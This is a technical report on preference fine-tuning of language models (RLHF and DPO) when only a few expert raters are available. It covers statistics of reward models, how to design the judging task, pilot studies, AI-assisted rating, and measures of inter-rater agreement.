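# Preference-based fine-tuning with a small pool of expert raters

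## How preference fine-tuning works and what changes when experts are scarce

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using human judgments about which of two answers is better. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Comparing answers is easier than writing them. Someone who could not write a good summary of a report can often tell which of two summaries is better, and thousands of such choices provide a usable training signal.

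Researchers developed preference fine-tuning on tasks that most people can judge after some instruction. In medicine, law, engineering and scientific research, few people can tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one, and their time is expensive. Each judgment may take them minutes or hours. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real occupational tasks, the professionals who graded work products took over an hour per judgment on average.

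A comparison is a prompt with two candidate answers, and a judgment is one rater's verdict on one comparison. If two experts rate the same comparison, they give two judgments, and both count against the budget.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Researchers call this model a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and they keep a frozen copy of the starting version as the reference policy. They sample two or more answers to each prompt, ask raters which is better, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score. Typically this network is a copy of the language model with the word-predicting output layer replaced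 by one that produces the score. It can therefore already process language, and mostly has to learn what raters value from the comparisons.

To get from verdicts to scores, most projects assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

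Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, sets out this limit formally.

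Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the observed verdicts become as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss on one judgment is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the formula above. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average over all judgments.

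The last step trains the policy to produce answers with high scores, and here the developers add a brake. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two have moved apart. To compute it, take the answers that the new policy produces, divide each one's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero when nothing has changed. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

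*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. When answers differ too much from that training data, the scores become unreliable, and further training to raise them can make the policy worse. This is known as overoptimization.

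### Direct preference optimization

Training two networks and then running reinforcement learning is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the reward model can drop out of the calculation altogether. Their method, DPO, rests on a short derivation. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form:

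$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

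$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels on subtraction. What remains contains no reward model, and putting it into the loss from the previous section gives the DPO loss:

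$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has made the chosen answer 2.7 times as likely as before and the rejected answer 2.7 times less likely. The two logarithms are 1 and −1, the bracket comes to 1, and the policy's implied probability that a rater would pick the chosen answer is 73%. The gradient gives most weight to the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better in tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

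The choice between the two routes is less clear when there are few expert judgments. A fitted reward model can score any number of answers that no expert has seen, while plain DPO learns only from the pairs in its data. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that a separate reward model can have the advantage when data efficiency matters most, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the raters' preferences. Both routes assume that a single score lies behind every verdict.

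### How many judgments the early projects used

Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, before anyone used it on chat models. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and said which behaviour looked better. Each robotics task took 700 comparisons and each game took 5,500. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. Raters needed three to five seconds for each one, so the backflip took less than an hour of their time. At fifteen minutes each, those 900 comparisons would have taken 225 hours.

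Language tasks needed more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training portion. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger without it.

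Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Those pairs were far from independent, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team had to treat each ranking as one unit instead.

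### What goes wrong with few judgments

With few judgments, the fitted scores are noisy. In classical statistics, the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so 400 comparisons would leave errors nearly 13 times as large as 64,832 would. Networks with billions of weights don't follow this formula closely, so direct measurements are more informative. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model, treated its judgments as correct, and trained smaller reward models on varying numbers of them. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models hardly improved on chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once did not help.

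The exact threshold may not hold for an expert project, because it was measured on GPT-3-generation models with at most 3 billion parameters and on prompts covering a very broad mix of tasks. An expert project usually has one narrow task. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other internal results. The concern remains that 700 judgments, which were enough for a simulated robot with a few joints, may not be enough for legal advice.

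More recent theory is kinder to small datasets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true quality a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if it may move a KL distance of at most $K$ from its starting point. Their answer is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Because the logarithm grows very slowly, the ceiling for 400 comparisons is about three quarters of the ceiling for 64,832 in the most favourable version of the theory, where every judged answer is a possible answer to every prompt. If only one judged answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the ratio falls to about 55%. These ceilings assume the best possible use of the data, and the experiments behind the law used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, which avoids the day-to-day inconsistency and disagreement of human experts. Once $K$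 exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy brings no more real gain and risks overoptimization, so a policy trained on fewer judgments should be kept closer to the reference.

The assumption of a single score also helps because it lets the reward model pool information across comparisons. If A beat B and B beat C, a model with scores predicts that A will beat C without a direct comparison. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, a 2026 paper, compares this with an estimator that learns every pair separately. In its toy example, where a single score explains all preferences, the bound on the pair-by-pair estimator's error is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of answers. But scores cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

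Unlike random noise, an individual expert's habits push the reward model in a consistent direction, and with a small pool they pass into it more or less undiluted. If 40 raters share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the verdicts; if five do, each supplies 20%. One cardiologist who always favours the answer with more caveats can then shift the whole reward model. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar effect even with their larger team. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, their model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that their instructions to labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims had led the reward model to favour hedging.

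"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also reports how well a reward model predicts the preferences of new people. The team split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers in the training data and 69.6% on the others. The drop is small, but each reward model had learned from about thirty screened labelers. A model trained on only four experts should not be expected to carry over to a fifth as well.

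Pooling verdicts from different people can mislead in a subtler way. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dumoulin and colleagues compared one rater who liked both very short and very long answers with two raters, one who liked short answers and one who liked long ones. The resulting models behaved very differently. Who gave each verdict can therefore matter as much as the verdict itself, and this is easy to record in a pool of five.

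A small budget also leaves little data for testing. The InstructGPT team had 17,887 validation prompts in addition to its training data. If a reward model gets 70 of 100 test comparisons right, its true accuracy probably lies between 61% and 79%. The model could be barely better than chance, or it could predict experts' preferences about as well as experts predict each other's.

### Too few hours, too few people, or too hard a task

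"Experts are scarce" can describe quite different situations, and money spent on the wrong one is mostly wasted.

Sometimes there are enough qualified people, and they largely agree, but each judgment takes so long that the total stays small. The remedy for this shortage of expert time is to make the judging task quicker, choose comparisons better, and send cases that don't need an expert to cheaper raters.

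A shortage of people is different, because more hours from the same five experts do not fix it. Suppose that experts across a profession vary in how often they choose the more cautious of two answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure). The average of five randomly chosen experts will then typically miss the profession's average by about 4.5 points, however many verdicts each one gives. With 400 verdicts in total, sampling noise adds about 2.5 points, for a combined error of about 5.1. Doubling the verdicts to 800 reduces the error only to 4.8, while spreading the original 400 over ten experts reduces it to 4.0. The remedy is therefore to recruit more experts, even if each can spare only an afternoon, and where that is impossible, to decide openly whose standards the model should follow. Liu and colleagues regard that decision as the central difficulty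 when raters differ, because a model can aim at an average view, a subgroup's view or an individual's, and the data do not determine which is right.

The third case is a task that experts themselves judge poorly. A lawyer may not know which of two contract clauses will hold up until a court tests them, and a chemist may not know which of two synthesis routes will work until someone tries them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless slips by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Such errors average out, but the number of verdicts needed rises quickly as they become more common. To detect a feature that improves answers only slightly, a team whose experts are right 60% of the time needs about sixteen times as many verdicts as one whose experts are right 90% of the time. If the experts are all taken in by the same confident but wrong answer, more verdicts won't help,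 because the model learns to produce more such answers. It helps to change the task, for instance by giving experts reference material, splitting a long answer into parts they can check, or waiting for an outcome. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate answers.

A project can have all of these problems at once, and each leads to a reward model that predicts badly. The cheapest way to tell them apart is a pilot in which experts judge some of the same pairs and explain their choices.

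### An example with 800 judgments

The rest of this report follows one invented project. Five experts have agreed to give 40 hours each, or 200 hours in total. At 15 minutes per comparison, that is enough time for 800 judgments, or 160 per expert. The team divides the judgments as follows.

| Part | Judgments | Expert hours | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | 12.5 | Trying out the instructions and the judging form |
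| Held-out expert set | 200 | 50 | Testing only: 100 comparisons, each judged by two experts |
| Training | 400 | 100 | Teaching the model what experts prefer |
| Final check | 150 | 37.5 | Comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's |

Only half of the 800 judgments are used for training, because a team with none left over cannot tell whether the training helped, did nothing or made the answers worse. Training on all 800 would cut the sampling error by about 30%. In summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, though they measured this between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and the gain may well be larger with fewer. Earlier projects also held back a large share of their data, even though their labels were far cheaper. Christiano and colleagues kept about 37% of their labels out of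 the fitting of each reward model, and 35% of the InstructGPT prompts were used for validation. In the example, 600 judgments are divided between training and the held-out set, which gets a third of them.

The team has to divide the comparisons between training and testing before training starts. Once a comparison has influenced the model, or even the choice between two versions of it, the model's result on that comparison overstates its performance, and by then the experts have no hours left to supply a replacement. The held-out comparisons should also come from a random sample of the prompts the model will face. If the team first picks the most instructive cases for training and tests on the rest, the test measures performance only on the kinds of cases left over.

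The 150 judgments for the final check are set aside as rater hours, because the answers they will compare do not exist until the policy has been trained. Verdicts on the old answers are a poor substitute. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but did not try to score, so volleys went on indefinitely. The early comparisons had covered only part of good play, and only someone looking at the new behaviour could have noticed.

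## Designing the judging task so that each expert hour counts

The team in the example has 200 expert hours and cannot buy more, so the value of those hours depends on whom it hires and what it asks them to do. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to help build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models on questions that include images. At that rate, a 15-minute judgment costs $62.50, and the 800 judgments that fit in 200 hours cost $50,000.

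### Who counts as an expert

A job title is usually too broad a criterion for matching experts to tasks. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited separately for each of the 30 academic subjects in one of their question sets. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judge pictures, and kept each of them to one genre. OpenAI matched less closely in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which had programmers with a median of five years' Python experience review code. Some of them did not know the software libraries the code used. Letting raters decline tasks doesn't solve this, since these programmers declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

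Companies often check raters by having a senior expert review a sample of their work. Checking preference judgments takes a large sample, because even careful raters disagree on close calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that on three of four public datasets an auditor would need 100 to 500 judgments per rater to tell careful work from careless, even under optimistic assumptions. Each expert in the example makes only 160 judgments.

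They propose showing raters some comparisons twice instead. If a rater pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the comparisons and guesses on the rest, the two verdicts match with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for attentive raters who change their minds. With $\delta = 0.1$, a fully attentive rater matches 95% of the time and one who attends to half the comparisons 72.5%. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each painting expert and found matches of between 78% and 93%. Their comparisons took less than half a minute, so the repeats cost each expert about a quarter of an hour. At 15 minutes each they would cost 7.5 hours, nearly a fifth of an expert's time. Someone who has spent that long on a contract will also remember it, and an expert who always picks the longer answer passes the test perfectly.

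For a pool of five, a short paid trial before hiring is probably better value. The team takes two or three good answers, puts one serious error into each and asks candidates to find it. McAleese and colleagues similarly paid programmers to plant bugs, though they used the results to train and test AI critics. Two or three answers are too few to rank good candidates, but enough to expose someone who doesn't read closely.

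### What form a verdict should take

Suppose an expert needs 6 minutes to check one answer and 3 minutes to weigh two answers against each other (both figures are invented). A full comparison then takes 15 minutes, as assumed in the example. The figures for the main formats are as follows.

| Format | Minutes per prompt | Prompts per hour | Yield per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 15 | 4 | 4 verdicts |
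| Choice with a strength ("better", "much better") | about 15 | 4 | 4 verdicts with strengths |
| Absolute scores for two answers | about 15 | 4 | 8 scores |
| Ranking of four answers | 39 | 1.5 | 1.5 rankings, or 9 overlapping pairs |

In the painting study, the same experts judged the same pictures both by scoring them and by choosing between pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared them directly, but on 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues converted their 1–5 scores into choices. One problem with scores is that people use the scale differently. One expert's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, although all of them had seen reference paintings for each level.

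The direct comparisons, however, took about 108 expert hours, while the scores took about 7. Fifty paintings make hundreds of pairs, so ranking a fixed collection by comparison is slow. Three experts' scores, about an hour and a half of work, correlated 0.91 with the whole panel's ranking by score. One expert's comparisons, about seven hours of work, correlated 0.86 with the panel's ranking by comparison. The contrast is rough because the two reference rankings differ, but it suggests that scoring was the better use of expert time there. But in fine-tuning, each prompt comes with its own two answers, and the expert has to read both whether scoring or comparing them, so comparing them takes little extra time.

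A comparison doesn't record whether the winning answer is any good. Even if both answers would harm a patient, one of them still wins. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each answer before the choice between them. These questions add little time because an expert has to look for errors anyway.

Experts need only one click to record how much better the winner is. The standard Bradley–Terry and DPO losses ignore this information, but *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train on relative strengths of preference. The method worked well when the researchers inferred strength from agreement between raters. Response times were much harder to use, which the researchers attributed to a complicated judging procedure. Experts will probably differ in how they use "much better", just as they do with scores, so it is safest to compare strengths only within one expert's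 verdicts.

A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. If an expert misreads the best answer and puts it last, that one mistake reverses all three comparisons involving it. If the six comparisons came from separate prompts, the same mistake would spoil only one. Rankings may therefore be less efficient than they look in the table, although *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls them more informative than single comparisons and about as easy to collect.

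The six verdicts also constrain one another. Six free choices can come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, but four answers have only $4! = 24$ possible orders. If the answers are equally good and the order is arbitrary, any two of A's results have a correlation of 1/3, so its three results say as much about A as

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 1.8$$

independent comparisons. And all six verdicts concern one prompt. The 100 training hours would cover about 154 prompts with rankings and 400 with pairs, which matters for a model that has to answer new questions. Ranking makes more sense when the prompt itself takes up most of the time. An expert who has just spent ten minutes on a patient's file may as well judge four short answers to it. The example team uses pairs.

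Whether to allow ties is a closer call. Forcing experts to choose between equally good answers produces verdicts that are little better than coin flips. But the standard Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, and if a fifth of the 400 training judgments are ties, 20 expert hours produce no direction to train on. Davidson's 1970 extension of the model, which Zhao and colleagues used, gives a tie the probability

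$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(q_A+q_B)/2}}{e^{q_A} + e^{q_B} + \nu\, e^{(q_A+q_B)/2}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the two scores and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With equal scores and $\nu = 0.5$, the chance is 20%, and it falls as the scores move apart. In the painting study some experts never declared a tie and one did so 25.7% of the time. Those who used the option more agreed less with the rest of the panel. It seems best to allow ties but tell experts to use them only when they would be equally content to see either answer go out. "I don't know" needs its own button, because it describes the expert and not the answers.

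Written reasons take a lot of expert time. OpenAI's programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a full critique of one answer, and at that pace 240 critiques would use up all 200 hours. A line naming the decisive flaw might take two minutes. That adds up to 27 hours across all 800 judgments, or as long as 107 judgments take, but less than two hours in the pilot. The team therefore asks for reasons throughout the pilot, where it needs them to interpret disagreements and later to write rubrics, and afterwards only when an expert reports a major error.

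### Instructions that experts read the same way

Yasunaga and colleagues had three experts judge each item. In early pilots, all three agreed on an answer's correctness 61% of the time. Several rounds of revision raised this to 75%.

The main change was to tell experts to look for major errors and omissions. Some had been flagging doubtful points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The new instructions limited them to objective errors. Serious omissions also counted as faults, so "this is a photo of a person" failed as a detailed description, and a mathematical solution with a gap in its logic failed too. The instructions listed misreading the image, faulty reasoning and mistakes in specialist knowledge as kinds of major error. On the final form, experts first report any major errors in each answer, with a brief explanation, and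 then choose the better answer.

Comparisons improved too, with "non-disagreement" rising from 63% to 75%. The paper does not define this term precisely, but it probably means that no expert preferred one answer while another preferred the other. A weaker definition, that the three experts did not give three different verdicts, is unlikely because random choices among three options would meet it 78% of the time.

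Rewriting the instructions raised agreement between two experts from 74% to 83%, counting the one pair in three that still agrees when three yes-or-no verdicts split. If every item has a right answer and experts err independently, each expert went from being right about 85% of the time to about 91%. That is about two thirds of the gain from keeping the old instructions and taking a majority vote of three experts, which would have reached 94% but required three verdicts per item instead of one.

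This is a favourable reading, because the team changed several things at once without a control group, and the experts may have improved with practice. High agreement also doesn't show that the judgments are accurate, since experts told to prefer the longer answer would agree almost perfectly. And if experts ignore minor faults, the model won't learn to avoid them, which may be acceptable in a picture caption but not in a prescription.

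Instructions should also specify whether a correct conclusion is enough. When the *Multimodal RewardBench* experts checked knowledge and mathematics answers that ended in the right result, they rejected 40% for faulty reasoning. The rating form should hide which model wrote each answer and randomize the answers' positions. In the painting study, every expert chose the picture labelled A more than half the time, and one did so in 70% of cases. Without random placement, such a pattern could reflect either position or quality.

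### Reading the pilot

In the example all five experts judge the same ten pairs, which uses up the 50 pilot judgments. If each expert has the same chance of picking the better answer on every pair, and they decide independently, the average results would be these:

| Chance of picking the better answer | Pairs split 5–0 | Pairs split 4–1 | Pairs split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
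| 70% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 85% | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Suppose the pilot produces three unanimous pairs, three split 4–1 and four split 3–2. That looks like the middle row, but experts who are right 85% of the time would still produce three or fewer unanimous pairs in more than a quarter of such pilots. Ten pairs are too few to settle much, and the experts' written reasons are more informative than the count.

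On three of the 3–2 pairs, two experts marked an answer down because it left out a standard warning, and the other three thought the warning optional. One sentence in the instructions stating whether the warning is required can settle this. On two of the 4–1 pairs, the same expert disagreed with the other four, and her reasons show that she works in a neighbouring specialty. The team should talk to her and perhaps send her different prompts. On the remaining 4–1 pair, the majority was wrong because four experts missed an incorrect dose that the fifth noticed. The experts need reference material or more time for such cases.

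In the last 3–2 pair, the raters all agree on the facts, but some put speed first and others put caution first. More raters would not settle this, so the team itself has to choose which comes first.

When experts disagree, the team can check whether one more sentence in the instructions would have changed anyone's verdict. If so, it should rewrite the instructions before adding raters, since otherwise it will be averaging answers to two different questions. Extra raters help when experts review their verdicts and find they made mistakes, because people tend to make mistakes on different items.

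It's worth running the pilot in two rounds of five pairs and revising the instructions in between. With so few pairs, only a very large improvement in agreement would be measurable, but the team can see whether the earlier reasons for disagreeing have gone. Experts should submit their verdicts before they discuss them. A one-hour call with all five experts takes as much expert time as 20 judgments, so most of the discussion is better done in writing. The pilot pairs should stay out of the held-out set, because the team has fitted its instructions to them.

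### Letting an AI assistant help the experts

A language model could criticize the answers before an expert reads them, look up facts or summarize long documents. OpenAI tried the first in 2024 with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained to point out errors in code. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors, and the model found more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also invented bugs. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone and reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, and they found about as many bugs with the model as it found alone. The study evaluated the critiques themselves, so it leaves open whether a critique helps someone pick the better of two answers.

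Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how AI help affected the accuracy of raters' verdicts. Crowd workers fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini, with one of nine kinds of AI help or none. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checking model was least confident, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, and raters shown search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's own verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall.

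In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them worse. Experts probably resemble the practised raters more than the beginners. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found similar deference to the model when they showed lay people its two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People also tended to focus on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

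Qualified experts also defer to AI advice, though how much accuracy they lose by doing so varies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. In a randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations and improved more often. Much of the difference may come from how often each system gave wrong advice.

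Evidence from physicians is also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomized trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. The review also cites an experiment in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent the drop. Paying for accuracy may not help either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that a model had already filled in. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, and people who liked AI less were more accurate.

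Deference also makes it harder to test an automated rater against the experts, which the team may later want to do. If the experts have been following a similar model, the automated rater will look better than it is. So unassisted experts should make the 200 held-out judgments and the 150 for the final check.

For the 400 training judgments, the team can try assistance that shows sources and quotations but no verdict. Summaries are riskier than quotations because an expert cannot notice a problem in a passage that the summary leaves out. The expert records a verdict first, then sees the evidence and may revise the verdict, and the form keeps both versions. At the rates in *Stuck on Suggestions*, assistance on 400 judgments would correct about 21 wrong verdicts and change about 27 right ones to wrong. If the revisions turn out that badly, the team can use the first verdicts without paying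 for new judgments.

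## Measuring the experts' reliability and combining their judgments

The example team has no answer key, but it can estimate how often each expert is right from how often pairs of experts give the same verdict. This estimate relies on certain assumptions, which need checking because experts who all learned the same mistake will agree even when they are wrong.

### Agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. In the pilot, all five experts judged the same ten comparisons, which gives ten pairs of raters for each comparison. When the experts are unanimous, all ten pairs agree. When they split 4–1, six pairs agree, and when they split 3–2, four do. With three unanimous comparisons, three 4–1 splits and four 3–2 splits, the average agreement is 64%.

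That sounds better than it is, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose the two experts who judge each of the 100 held-out comparisons agree on 71 of them, and choose answer A as often as answer B. Then $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.71 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.42. Such values are not unusual. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three raters compared answers to clinical questions, and the kappas for their three pairings were 0.36, 0.43 and 0.49.

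The form in the example randomizes the answers' positions, which keeps the A and B labels roughly balanced, but other labels can be very lopsided. If two experts each pass 90% of answers as free of major errors, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 89.1% of one small model's answers and on 82.9% of a larger model's, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians could agree often just by marking most of them wrong. When labels are extremely lopsided, kappa stops being informative. Two legal annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) scored text on five-point scales and came within one point of each other at least 89% of the time, but they gave most items the same score, which made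 kappa unstable. Statisticians have criticized kappa on these grounds for years, as *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) notes. It is best to report raw agreement, kappa and the mix of labels together.

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters. In the held-out set, different pairings of the five experts judge different comparisons, and for this Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable:

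$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same comparison, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the comparisons. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even if some rated only some of the items. On a numerical scale, it can also treat a three-point difference as a larger disagreement than a one-point difference. In the example, alpha is about 0.42 for the held-out set and, if the labels are balanced, 0.29 for the pilot. The physicians in the German study reached an average alpha of 0.598 on whether answers were correct, but only 0.208 on how difficult the questions were.

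Average agreement across the whole pool can hide large differences between pairs of raters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports markedly higher agreement after excluding two of the annotators. A team should therefore check agreement for every pair, but it shouldn't drop people just because they lower the average. In the pilot, the expert who disagreed with the other four was the only one who noticed an incorrect dose.

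Small samples also make these figures imprecise. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinical experts rated 60 items and reached a kappa of 0.40 on one criterion, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. If the experts in the example agree on 71 of 100 comparisons, their true rate of agreement is probably between 62% and 80%.

Self-consistency is how often an expert gives the same answer when shown the same comparison again, and it can be surprisingly low. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues had experts rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and all the others moved by one point. The researchers don't report how many scores this covers, but it could be as few as eight, since all the paper's percentages are multiples of 12.5%. A one-point change would also often leave an expert's preference between two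 proposals unchanged.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every expert picks the better answer with the same probability $p$, whichever position it is in, and that one expert's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. Rearranging the equation gives $(2p-1)^2 = 2 \times 0.71 - 1 = 0.42$. This is the same number as kappa, and with balanced labels it always will be. The uncertainty in the agreement carries over, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to 89%.

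Experts are rarely equally good. If one is right with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the chance that they agree, in a form that Liu and colleagues use in *How Humans Help LLMs*, is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The agreement rate between two experts gives one equation with two unknowns, the experts' accuracies. An agreement rate of 71% fits two experts who are each right 82% of the time, but it fits accuracies of 90% and 76%, or 100% and 71%, just as well.

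A third expert solves the problem. Let $d = 2p - 1$ for each expert, so that $d$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The formula then becomes $2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = d_i d_j$. Suppose the first and second experts agree on 80% of comparisons, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 66%:

$$d_1 d_2 = 0.60 \qquad d_1 d_3 = 0.40 \qquad d_2 d_3 = 0.32$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the last gives $d_1^2 = 0.75$, so $d_1$ is 0.87. Division then gives 0.69 for the second expert and 0.46 for the third. The three accuracies are about 0.93, 0.85 and 0.73.

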